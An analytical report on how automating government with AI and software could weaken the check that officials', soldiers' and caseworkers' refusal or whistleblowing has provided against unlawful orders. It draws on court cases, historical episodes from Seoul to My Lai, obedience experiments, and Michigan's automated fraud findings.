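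Human staff may object out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but O'Keefe notes that an AI system would have neither motive. Its designers would have to give it some other basis for refusing. Legislators have a much weaker motive to expose a president from their own party than one from a rival party.

It is hard for people, machines or records to provide an independent check on the executive if it can alter or dismiss them. A department might reconfigure its AI system, restrict access to its logs or cancel a supplier's contract. Inspectors general have legal powers to investigate, but O'Keefe and colleagues cite their mass firings as one reason to doubt that the United States is ready for an automated executive.

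Even a holder with all of these may have nobody who can lawfully receive its report. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an attack that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would state the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral damage, and confirm that officials had assessed whether the attack was proportionate. Because a written notice is easy to falsify, the committee could also privately question the technical staff who reviewed the deployment. Malik and colleagues expect false testimony to be harder to sustain than a false notice, but know of no direct test of this in classified oversight.

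They then examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often deny them information about particular ongoing operations. At most one of the six could lawfully receive the notice today, so the other countries would have to change their laws first.

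## The view that officials' resistance was never a dependable or legitimate check

Forethought and O'Keefe both treat officials' capacity to refuse as a protection that a state should keep or replace. Critics doubt that it was worth much. They argue that resistance is illegitimate, because unelected officials have no right to obstruct those whom the voters chose, and unreliable, because officials resist too erratically to protect anyone. Someone can accept one of these claims without the other, for example by thinking that the clerks were entitled to refuse the minister's list but still expecting most of them to process it.

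### Elected presidents and unelected officials

Voters who dislike a president's policy can vote against him or his party, but they can't vote out an official who quietly shelves a policy they wanted. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, made this point to Rozenshtein in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* when he asked why it would be bad for AI to give a president firmer control of his own officials. "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't", he said.

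The Supreme Court adopted a similar argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Congress had long allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service did not fit his priorities, and the court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove subordinates who use his power, because only then are they "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

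Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts, wrote that the notion of technical experts neutrally charting the nation's path had soon begun to look "quaint", in a passage quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. If he is right, an official who resists a policy is often just acting on her own political preference.

The ruling concerned a commissioner, but it probably also covers the heads of similar commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. In February 2026, the administration issued a separate rule for lower-ranking officials, the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*. It creates a class of career employees, called Schedule Policy/Career, whom agencies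 can dismiss more easily. The rule affects about 50,000 employees, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). They hold posts that influence policy, so a clerk who processes benefit files would probably keep her protection.

The official justification for the rule is democratic. *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees in Policy Roles* refers to staff who "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives". The Office of Personnel Management's guidance to agencies calls "policy resistance" a longstanding and pervasive problem, citing surveys, academic research and examples. *Trump team* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that resistance by career staff at the Environmental Protection Agency helped inspire the rule. But the personnel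 office works for the president whose directives are at issue, and about 94 per cent of the public comments on its proposal opposed the rule.

The quoted phrase does not distinguish lawful directives from unlawful ones. Other laws still protect an employee who refuses to break the law, but she may have to show that she did so. Federal News Network reports that employees affected by the new rule can no longer appeal disciplinary actions. An agency could therefore dismiss an employee for resisting policy when she had actually refused an illegal instruction, and she would have one fewer place to prove it.

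Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter's case, wrote that the majority had turned the president's duty to see the laws faithfully executed into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress had written the limits on dismissal. An official who follows a statute against the president's wishes may therefore be carrying out the decision of an elected majority.

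Rozenshtein's broader answer to Goldsmith was that, on one account of democracy, a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service expresses what people want better than the president alone does. He also warned that policy might swing violently each time the presidency changed hands. When Rozenshtein compared strong presidential control to dictatorship, Goldsmith objected that the comparison fails if the president is elected and his AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such obedience, and that Congress may lack the will to require it. Goldsmith's defence of an AI-run executive therefore assumes that the AI follows the law, and would not cover a system loyal only to the president.

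### Soldiers who judge politics

The legitimacy objection is stronger against soldiers, because they have weapons. In 2025 Graham Parsons, who had just resigned from teaching at the US Military Academy, argued that military leaders may be morally obliged to refuse some extraordinary orders that are not clearly illegal. In *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations* (2025), Kori Schake, who directs foreign and defence policy research at the American Enterprise Institute, praised his resignation but rejected his argument. She thinks almost nobody in the American armed forces is qualified to judge which lawful orders corrode democracy, and she expects that if officers tried, the armed forces would become insubordinate and unable to fight.

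Schake uses the word *praetorianism* for soldiers who believe they know better than their civilian superiors what society needs. The word comes from the Praetorian guards, whom Hume used to explain a limit on tyrants, but soldiers can also limit or remove an elected leader. Schake says democracies have historically turned into dictatorships by inviting the military to settle political disputes.

She proposes two tests of healthy relations between soldiers and civilians: whether the president can dismiss any officer he likes, and whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. An officer who receives a lawful order may obey it or resign. If a lawful order threatens democracy, courts and legislators should make it unlawful, and until they do, the armed forces should be inert.

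That remedy may come too late, because soldiers can carry out an order in an afternoon, while Congress needs months to pass a statute and the president may then veto it. Schake accepts this risk because she thinks an army that protects voters from their own choices is just as dangerous.

### Resistance can help or harm

Officials who feel free to disobey won't always do so in a good cause. In 1861 General John C. Frémont, who commanded Union forces in the American West, declared martial law on his own authority. He proclaimed slaves in Missouri free and ordered his troops to execute captured guerrillas without trial. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) recounts that President Lincoln urged him to reconsider, then overruled both orders and removed him from command. Lincoln called the proclamation "simply 'dictatorship'". Most people today would welcome the emancipation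 and condemn the executions, but Frémont ordered both because he trusted his own judgement over the president's.

Obedience can also protect people. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent the 101st Airborne Division to Little Rock, Arkansas, to escort nine Black children into a school that the courts had ordered to desegregate. If those soldiers had felt entitled to refuse a domestic mission they found distasteful, some might not have protected the children from the mob.

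In the benefits office, protection depends on luck. If twenty of the sixty clerks refuse to process the minister's list, 2,000 people keep their payments until a supervisor reassigns the files, and 4,000 lose them at once. The only difference between the two groups is which clerks were assigned their files. A clerk who supports the opposition might refuse this list but willingly process one that names the minister's supporters. She could also deliberately delay the file of a claimant she dislikes.

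The case for software is that a program applies one rule to every file, unaffected by grudges or fatigue. If the rule contains a mistake, it affects every claimant in the same position. That makes it easier to detect than the different mistakes sixty clerks can make, and a single correction can fix it for everyone. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that software should be compared with the officials it would replace, since neither is perfect.

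As an example of how consistency could go wrong, he said it would be fairly easy to build a model that scores every asylum application, which a president could then tune to reject or accept them all. Every applicant would be treated equally, but if the model rejected everyone, people with good claims would be denied asylum that some human officers might have granted. The minister's upload is consistent in the same way, since it stops all 6,000 payments. Software makes decisions fairer only if the people who set its rules want fair decisions, and it gives those people more control over the result.

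An erratic check can still be useful. A minister who can't tell which of sixty clerks will talk to a reporter has a reason not to send the list, even if the other fifty-nine would obey. How much this deterrent matters depends on how often officials have refused orders or reported them.

### Two orders to stop 6,000 payments

Defenders of refusal answer the democratic objection by separating unlawful orders from unwelcome policies. Suppose a party wins an election after promising to abolish a housing supplement. The legislature votes to end it, and the minister tells the benefits office to stop paying its 6,000 recipients. A clerk who thinks this cruel can tell her superiors so, campaign against it in her own time, or resign. If she deliberately delays the files instead, she is substituting her own judgement for that of the elected legislature, and the critics are right to object. Schake gives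 a military parallel in the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, which commanders advised against and then carried out.

The minister's original list also stops 6,000 payments, and the clerk may feel no more strongly about it. But if the minister cites political opposition as the reason in his letter, he has no legal power to issue the order. The legislature decided who should receive benefits, and a clerk who refuses to stop them is upholding its decision. Roberts' argument doesn't support the order, because voters gave the minister authority to govern only under the law.

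American military law draws the same distinction. Maurer, a retired army lawyer who now teaches law, writes that, contrary to a common belief, only illegality excuses an officer's disobedience, however unethical the order may be. A soldier who kills unarmed prisoners can't plead that he was following orders, because such an order is manifestly unlawful.

### An order on the line

Some orders are hard to classify. In Maurer's hypothetical case, an unpopular president is running for re-election while protests in American cities, mostly non-violent but widespread, close shops and overwhelm the police. A few weeks before the vote, he orders the country's most senior officer to rewrite the rules on force so that troops may kill to prevent attacks on property, even if those attacks are neither imminent nor life-threatening. He then orders General Arthur, who commands forces within the United States,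 to send military police, intelligence units and aircraft to help the police confront the protesters.

The president has not invoked the Insurrection Act, the main law that lets him use troops against unrest at home. The Justice Department has circulated a draft opinion that he doesn't need to invoke it. Pentagon lawyers have doubts, partly because shooting looters and fleeing suspects may violate the Constitution, but they refuse to put those doubts in writing.

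Arthur may endanger citizens who are exercising their rights if he obeys, but refusing undermines civilian control of the military and may change the course of an election. He must disobey an unlawful order, but Maurer finds no rule that settles who decides whether the order is unlawful. A designer of law-following AI would face the same difficulty, because before building a system to do Arthur's job she would have to choose which lawyers it should defer to. If it deferred to the Justice Department, it would send the troops.

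Military criminal law gives Arthur little guidance. Schake thinks anyone who refused a lawful order during operations would almost certainly face a court martial. Maurer thinks generals who take orders directly from the president are in a different position, because the usual offences involve disobeying a superior commissioned officer or another member of the armed forces, and the president is a civilian. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on broad charges such as "conduct unbecoming an officer", which they almost never use for disobedience. The president could still replace Arthur with a more willing commander, or issue an executive order changing the official explanation of what makes an order lawful.

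Maurer wants Congress to write a narrow *safe harbour* into law, setting out when a senior officer could object without penalty. He starts from a test by John Dehn, another legal scholar. The officer would have to be morally certain that the order clearly violated the law or gravely damaged a constitutional principle "of the highest order". The officer could then take only steps that were necessary to block the order and did less constitutional harm than the order would. Maurer admits that Dehn doesn't explain how to identify the highest principles, or what to do when two of them conflict, which is Arthur's problem.

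He adds his own proposal, a duty to report. If the president refused to reconsider after hearing the officer's advice, the officer would have to promptly inform the senior members of both parties on the armed services committees. An officer who resigned in good faith would keep his pension, but no officer would gain the power to arrest or remove civilian leaders. The duty to report partly answers Schake's objection, because a general who reports an order to Congress leaves elected people to decide what to do about it. The democratic case against whistleblowing to a lawful recipient is therefore weaker than the case against refusal.

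### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- How well did human refusal work? The answer depends on how often soldiers and officials refused unlawful orders, and on whether they refused lawful ones just as often.
- How many people does a government still need? Forethought expects AI to reduce the number, while Lindsay expects automated armed forces to need more.
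- Who chooses the people who remain? Defenders of a unitary executive want the president to be able to remove anyone who uses his power. To their opponents, the same power looks like a means of coup-proofing.
- Where does the legal duty to refuse lie when software carries out the order? It might fall on the commander who gives the instruction, the operator who starts the system or the engineer who designed it. It might also fall on nobody.
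- Can engineers, AI systems or audit logs do what the clerks did, and would they be any more dependable?

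## How often soldiers' refusal has stopped an unlawful order

Nobody can calculate how often soldiers have refused unlawful orders, because an officer's refusal may become famous while an order that everyone obeys may leave no record. The evidence is some well-documented cases, a statistical comparison of uprisings, and experiments on obedience.

### South Korea, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Under South Korea's constitution, a majority of the Assembly's members can vote to end martial law, so Yoon had to keep them from meeting. At 01:02 they voted to end it, and he complied within hours.

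*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers helped the members gain that time. The army's helicopters needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, which delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, did nothing after Yoon telephoned him to demand help with arrests.

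Military lawyers also objected. All seven in the counterintelligence command's legal office opposed a plan to seize the election commission's servers, partly because nobody had specified a crime. Troops went to the commission anyway, but they stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024), and left without the servers once the Assembly voted. At the army's 1st Corps, a legal officer advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops.

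Kim and the lawyers openly refused, but much of the other resistance was deliberate delay. Many others obeyed, including Kim Hyun-tae, a special forces commander who led troops that broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power, and was sentenced to 12 years in prison (The Korea Times, *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role*, 2026). Won credits the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, with ignoring an order to arrest lawmakers. But Cho had also sent police to the Assembly, and Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court removed him for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful.

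The same court had removed Yoon in April 2025. In February 2026, a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* describes the verdict as resting mainly on his use of troops to paralyse the Assembly. The criminal court acquitted two defendants because prosecutors had not shown that the two shared his aim. An appeals court will rule on Yoon's case on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

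In September 2026, another panel of judges came closer to saying whether the soldiers' reluctance had mattered when it sentenced five senior commanders to between 9 and 18 years. One of them, Lee Jin-woo, had told his troops to go unarmed, and they had used no direct force. The judges counted this in his favour, but they attributed the lack of force to the passivity of field commanders and soldiers and to citizens' resistance (Choi [최], 2026, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, in Korean).

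The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) credits lower-ranking soldiers with a crucial part in the outcome. But citizens and lawmakers also barricaded the Assembly's doors, and the court that convicted Yoon did not consider his plan very sophisticated. The time the officers gained was useful because a parliament was nearby, willing to meet and legally able to end the emergency.

### Leipzig, October 1989

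East Germany's rulers backed down when faced with a larger crowd. After protests across the country, its leader, Erich Honecker, ordered local officials on 8 October 1989 to stop any further unrest as soon as it began. Police in Leipzig planned to prevent the next evening's march or, if that failed, to split it up and arrest the leaders. The authorities had about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret police and factory militiamen. More than 70,000 people marched, and at 18:35 the authorities gave up their plan to break up the march.

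Accounts differ on who made the decision. In *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999), the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle writes that the local police chief got the interior minister's agreement to act only in self-defence. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* emphasises the acting local party secretary, who revoked the order on his own authority when he could not reach Honecker by telephone. He had also asked Egon Krenz, another party leader, whether to break up the march at the railway station, but the marchers had passed it by the time Krenz rang back.

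The militiamen refused most clearly. Only one battalion arrived at full strength, while five companies had between 40.2 and 58.3 per cent of their men. Hertle writes that half the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides, but he thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the security forces' will to act. The National Security Archive points to Soviet advice against using force, and DW suggests that men prepared for a riot did not know how to respond to a peaceful march. The militia's absence probably made an attack harder, but the police might have called it off even if every militiaman had come.

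### Beijing and My Lai

Earlier that year, a Chinese general had refused a similar order but failed to stop it. On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian's superiors told him to send 15,000 soldiers of the 38th Group Army into Beijing to impose martial law on a city full of protesters. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) includes a record of his secret court martial, taken from a leaked video. Xu told the judges that the protests were a political movement and needed a political solution. He said that the lines are clear in a battle, but that soldiers in Beijing would not be able to separate "good people and bad people".

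He told his superiors that they could dismiss him, but under pressure from them he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, adding that he would not command the operation himself. At his trial he said he thought the unit should carry out the order, though he was unwilling to take part. His lawyer argued in mitigation that he had not obstructed the troops.

The 38th went into Beijing without Xu, alongside other units. Soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people on 3 and 4 June, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu went to prison, and *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* gives his sentence as five years. He had one of the most senior posts in the operation, but the army could replace him within days.

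Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, partly succeeded in stopping a massacre. On 16 March 1968 he was flying over the Vietnamese village of My Lai while soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed its inhabitants. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) recounts that he landed several times to help villagers and confronted Calley, who told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to get people out of a bunker, telling his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

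Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, and he did not answer to Calley. Some soldiers on the ground did refuse to shoot, but their comrades kept shooting. Thompson rescued about a dozen people and reported the killing by radio, after which senior officers ordered the troops to stop. By then they had killed between 175 and 500 people. The army covered up the massacre for more than a year, until a former soldier, Ron Ridenhour, wrote to members of Congress and the journalist Seymour Hersh published the story. In this case reporting achieved more than refusal, though most of the victims were already dead.

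### Defections across 323 campaigns

Individual cases can't show whether refusal generally makes a difference. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan looked for a pattern across 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns achieved their goals 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones.

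They also recorded whether security forces had defected, meaning that soldiers had stopped carrying out the government's orders on a large scale. A single officer's refusal would not count. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when security forces defected, and large nonviolent campaigns were the most likely to bring this about. But only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved such defections.

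It is difficult to tell whether defections cause campaigns to succeed. Soldiers have good reason to abandon a government they expect to fall, so a campaign's approaching success may cause the defections. A huge crowd may also persuade both soldiers to stay at home and a ruler to resign, without the first causing the second. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for factors such as a campaign's size and the type of government, but these controls can't fully separate the explanations because defections don't happen at random.

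Their data also cover campaigns rather than individual orders. A government that quietly stops 6,000 opponents' benefits may face no campaign, and the study could not show how many clerks would obey. The study is good evidence that mass refusal weakens a government already facing an uprising, but it provides little evidence of how often individual soldiers or officials refuse.

### Evidence for obedience

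Christopher Browning found that refusal could be rare even when it carried little risk. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), he used the post-war interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, at Józefów in occupied Poland, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, ordered them to round up the town's Jews and shoot the women, children and elderly. Trapp was visibly distressed and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

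About a dozen men accepted the offer to be excused from the shooting. Others asked to stop after it began, or hid. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided killing, while at least 80 per cent continued until the squads had shot about 1,500 people. The men who refused were insulted but not seriously punished. Browning thought conformity was an important reason most men continued, since a policeman who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and seemed to reproach them.

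At Józefów, each policeman walked into the woods beside the person he was about to shoot. Afterwards the battalion's superiors gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries from the Soviet Union and had the policemen guard victims or force them onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. The men found this much easier because they did not have to watch the killing. By Browning's count, the battalion took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000 more.

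Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogations and, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argued that most of the men killed because they hated Jews. He and Browning disagreed about motives, but both concluded that the men could have declined and that few did.

Stanley Milgram tested obedience in a laboratory at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In his best-known result, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. He then varied the arrangement, with 40 volunteers each time:

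| Arrangement | Volunteers who continued to the end |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room, heard only when he pounds on the wall | 26 |
| Victim in another room, but his protests are audible | 25 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 |
| Volunteer must press the victim's hand onto the shock plate | 12 |
| Two other participants, both actors, refuse to continue | 4 |
| Another person gives the shocks while the volunteer does a supporting task | 37 |

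Volunteers in Milgram's experiments were less willing to keep giving shocks when they were close to the victim, and even less willing when others refused too. When someone else pressed the switch, nearly everyone cooperated. Milgram compared these helpers to officials who do the paperwork for a killing they never see. An engineer who keeps an automated weapon running has a similar supporting role, but no experimenter stands over her.

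When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers went on to give the strongest shock. Some slow-walked his orders by giving weaker shocks than he had asked for while assuring him that they were doing as he said.

In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), Gina Perry used recordings of Milgram's experiments to show that the experimenter often departed from his script to press reluctant volunteers. She and her colleagues found in 2020 that volunteers who fully believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. Milgram may therefore have overstated how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

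Milgram's basic finding has held up better. In 2009, Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment, stopping for ethical reasons after 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be released. Seventy per cent of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's version. The exact percentages do not predict how many soldiers would refuse, because a laboratory volunteer can walk out without facing a court martial.

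### Seeing victims, expecting company and having time

Refusers in these cases usually knew whom an order would harm. Thompson saw the bodies from the air, Leipzig's militiamen lived among the marchers, and Xu could picture armed soldiers in a crowd. They were more effective when they could expect others to refuse too. A militiaman could hear his workmates talk about staying at home, but Xu received his order at a meeting where his superiors pressed him to comply. Most successful refusers could also delay, as Kim did with the helicopters, whereas Xu's superiors could telephone another officer instead.

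None of this guarantees refusal. The policemen at Józefów saw their victims and had their commander's permission to step aside, yet most of them fired.

Only some automated systems hide the victims from the operator. The interior ministry in Berlin watched the crowds in Leipzig on a silent live television feed, and the pictures shocked its staff into realising that they could not clear the streets. A drone's camera might also show its operator a crowd of civilians. But an operator who sees only a list of coordinates selected by software has less reason to object than a soldier at the scene.

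She also has fewer colleagues who might refuse with her. If half the human crews in an army stay home, commanders notice, and the other crews may find the courage to join them. A thousand drones running the same software will probably all carry out the order or all reject it, and the few people who maintain them may never meet, so each has less reason to expect others to refuse.

Time is the easiest of these conditions for automation to remove. If drones could seal a parliament within minutes of an order, nobody would have 40 minutes to stall. Designers can preserve a delay by requiring human approval at some point, as Seoul's airspace rules did. An automated replacement for Colonel Kim might also have rejected a flight with no stated purpose, but unless its designers had made it check the answer, an officer could probably have gotten approval by typing "training exercise".

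Probasco and Jang consider whether a machine could do what Thompson did. They imagine a drone over a future My Lai that recognises civilians, warns the soldiers and reports any commander who ignores it. This was not possible when they wrote in 2025, though they thought it increasingly plausible. The drone could observe a whole village and alert headquarters at once, but a lieutenant who ignored Thompson could also ignore a drone. Letting it fire on soldiers who disobeyed would solve that problem, but would also give a machine authority over when to shoot them, and Probasco and Jang stop short of recommending it.

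## What caseworkers could do before automation, and who decides afterwards

A benefits clerk rarely has to defy an order as openly as Colonel Kim did in Seoul, because she can often change how a rule affects someone without telling anybody. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the standard account of this power, Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, since what citizens get from the state is whatever these workers decide to give them.

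### Why front-line staff have discretion

Lipsky doubted that managers could ever remove this discretion. Some of the work is too complicated for written instructions, and a police officer breaking up a fight can't consult a manual. People also want officials to take account of individual circumstances. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce only some of them and had to choose which.

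Managers also depended on the people they supervised. Dismissing a public employee was slow and expensive, and staff could retaliate by enforcing rules too strictly. Police officers who disliked their captain, for example, could enforce every parking rule until the public complained.

Lipsky's examples show how officials used this freedom. A New York drug law imposed life imprisonment on addicts who occasionally sold a dose of their methadone. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, thought this too harsh and charged them with lesser crimes. Veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them later, so doctors apparently recorded patients as awaiting admission when they had no plan to admit them. Once the hospitals could treat outpatients openly, the number of people "awaiting admission" at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months.

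Other officials used their discretion only to avoid work. Boston's housing inspectors learned to visit when tenants were likely to be out, because they could drop a complaint after three failed visits. As Chang and Brewer (2022) point out, Lipsky traced discretion to the dilemmas of the job, not to officials' own values. The inspectors had the same kind of freedom as Kuh, but only Kuh used it to resist a law he thought unjust.

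### From street level to system level

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took this freedom away from officials in two Dutch agencies. At the agency that awarded student grants, officials originally knew many of the students, telephoned them to ask how they were, and estimated the income of parents who kept poor accounts. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s they also proposed the decisions, and an official pressed a button to accept. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed in students' forms and the computer made the decisions. By 2002 students were beginning to enter the data themselves.

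Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a *screen-level bureaucracy*, in which officials handle cases through a computer that does much of the deciding. A hypothetical benefit claim shows what changes at each stage. A baker loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. The office sends her a questionnaire, and under its rules her payments stop if she does not reply within ten days. She is in hospital when the questionnaire arrives.

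In a street-level office, a caseworker decides the case. He has met the baker, and when her sister calls to explain, he can keep the file open or record the form as received on time. His supervisor may have to sign the decision, and a stricter colleague might have stopped the money.

In a screen-level office, the computer displays "no reply: stop payment" to a clerk who has never met her. If the clerk can reject the proposal, as the Dutch grant officers still could in the early 1980s, he can keep her payments going, but only if he hears about the hospital and the software accepts it as a reason. If his job is only to enter forms, he has nothing to enter because she has not replied.

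In a system-level office, the software stops the payment on the eleventh day and prints a letter without anyone there having seen her name. A designer effectively made the decision, perhaps years earlier, by translating "fails to reply" into "no form recorded by day ten" and adding no exception for illness. An official will read the file only if the baker objects, and even then may have no power to help. Dutch prosecutors, for example, could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but after 1990 the law no longer allowed this.

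Designers therefore have discretion of their own. They choose definitions, settle the meaning of vague terms and decide which databases to connect. The designers of the student grant system built in one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and the computer applied it to every student concerned until an administrative court rejected it.

### Whether discretion disappears

Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed legislation. They expected automation to be easiest where the law has an if/then structure, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

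Later researchers disagreed about how much freedom front-line staff keep. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), Aurélien Buffat contrasted a "curtailment" thesis, that technology restricts officials, with an "enablement" thesis, that it can also give officials and citizens new resources. He thought the result depended on the setting. In *Digital discretion* (2018), Peter André Busch and Helle Zinner Henriksen reviewed 44 articles and concluded that software can strengthen values such as equal treatment, but generally does less for professional judgement and personal relationships. There is a similar dispute about managers. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* describes commentators who believe that procedures, budgets and surveillance have ended front-line discretion, and says Lipsky gave reasons to doubt this.

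Work on AI has shifted attention from how much discretion officials have to how much they differ from one another. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) accept that better information processing could replace some of what discretion does, such as filling gaps in instructions. But they draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that a public service benefits from employing people with different moral dispositions. In an office of sixty clerks, a lenient one may notice a cruel result and a suspicious one may ask why so many files name opposition councillors. Schmitz and Bryson think this variety makes it possible for officials to question instructions and blow the whistle, and that AI could reduce that variety.

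They do not think this is inevitable. They would introduce AI only where named people remain accountable, staff can check that the system works, and the agency can serve the public as well as before. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that automation can leave citizens without reasons they understand and courts without a record they can review. Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures how often officials questioned an instruction before and after an agency adopted AI.

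AI might also restore some flexibility that older software lacked. Bovens and Zouridis suggested in 2002 that less rigid programming could one day take account of special circumstances. A language model could identify from a letter by the baker's sister that a hospital stay explains the missing form. Whether it could continue the payments would still depend on what its designers and the agency had authorised.

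### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency came close to the system-level extreme. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which private contractors had helped develop. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud, and recovered money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. The Wisconsin Law Review reports that the state laid off many staff and used computerised processes instead. The agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

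The software used logic trees, which lead from one answer to the next until they reach a decision. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of an appeal in the case, explains that failing to return a questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. Michigan would have treated the baker in hospital as a fraudster. State law then set penalties of 400 per cent, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

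The agency also averaged wages. Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses his job, and claims benefit for the other eight. His employer reports only the quarterly total. The agency divides it by thirteen and gets $500 a week, so he appears to have worked all quarter and hidden his earnings. Robodebt relied on a similar calculation. A caseworker could have found out when he worked by asking the employer for weekly figures, although the agency later found that employers were often slow to provide them.

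Estimates of the error rate vary because they cover different cases. The widely repeated figure of 93 per cent comes from an early review of only some of the findings, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The final count appears in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed:

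| How the agency originally decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had therefore often detected a real payment error but wrongly classified it as fraud. Intent is hard to express as an if/then rule, which made fraud poorly suited to the kind of automation Bovens and Zouridis had described.

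The lower reversal rate in the second row suggests that investigators may have caught some mistakes. But the agency did not send them cases at random, so those cases may have been stronger. Staff involvement also did little to correct a bad rule. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in cases involving staff to the averaging of wages. An investigator who accepted the averaged figure would reach the same conclusion as the computer.

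The US District Court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes some agency staff who dealt only with what happened after a finding. Debra Singleton's collections unit telephoned people about their debts and told anyone who wanted to dispute the finding to hang up and call customer service. Singleton said she knew nothing of the alleged error rate, and she had no power to stop collection. Employees in another unit assembled files on bankrupt claimants for the state's lawyers without reviewing the documents. Staff in both units could have resigned or complained, but they couldn't refuse to judge whether a claimant was guilty, because nobody had asked them to.

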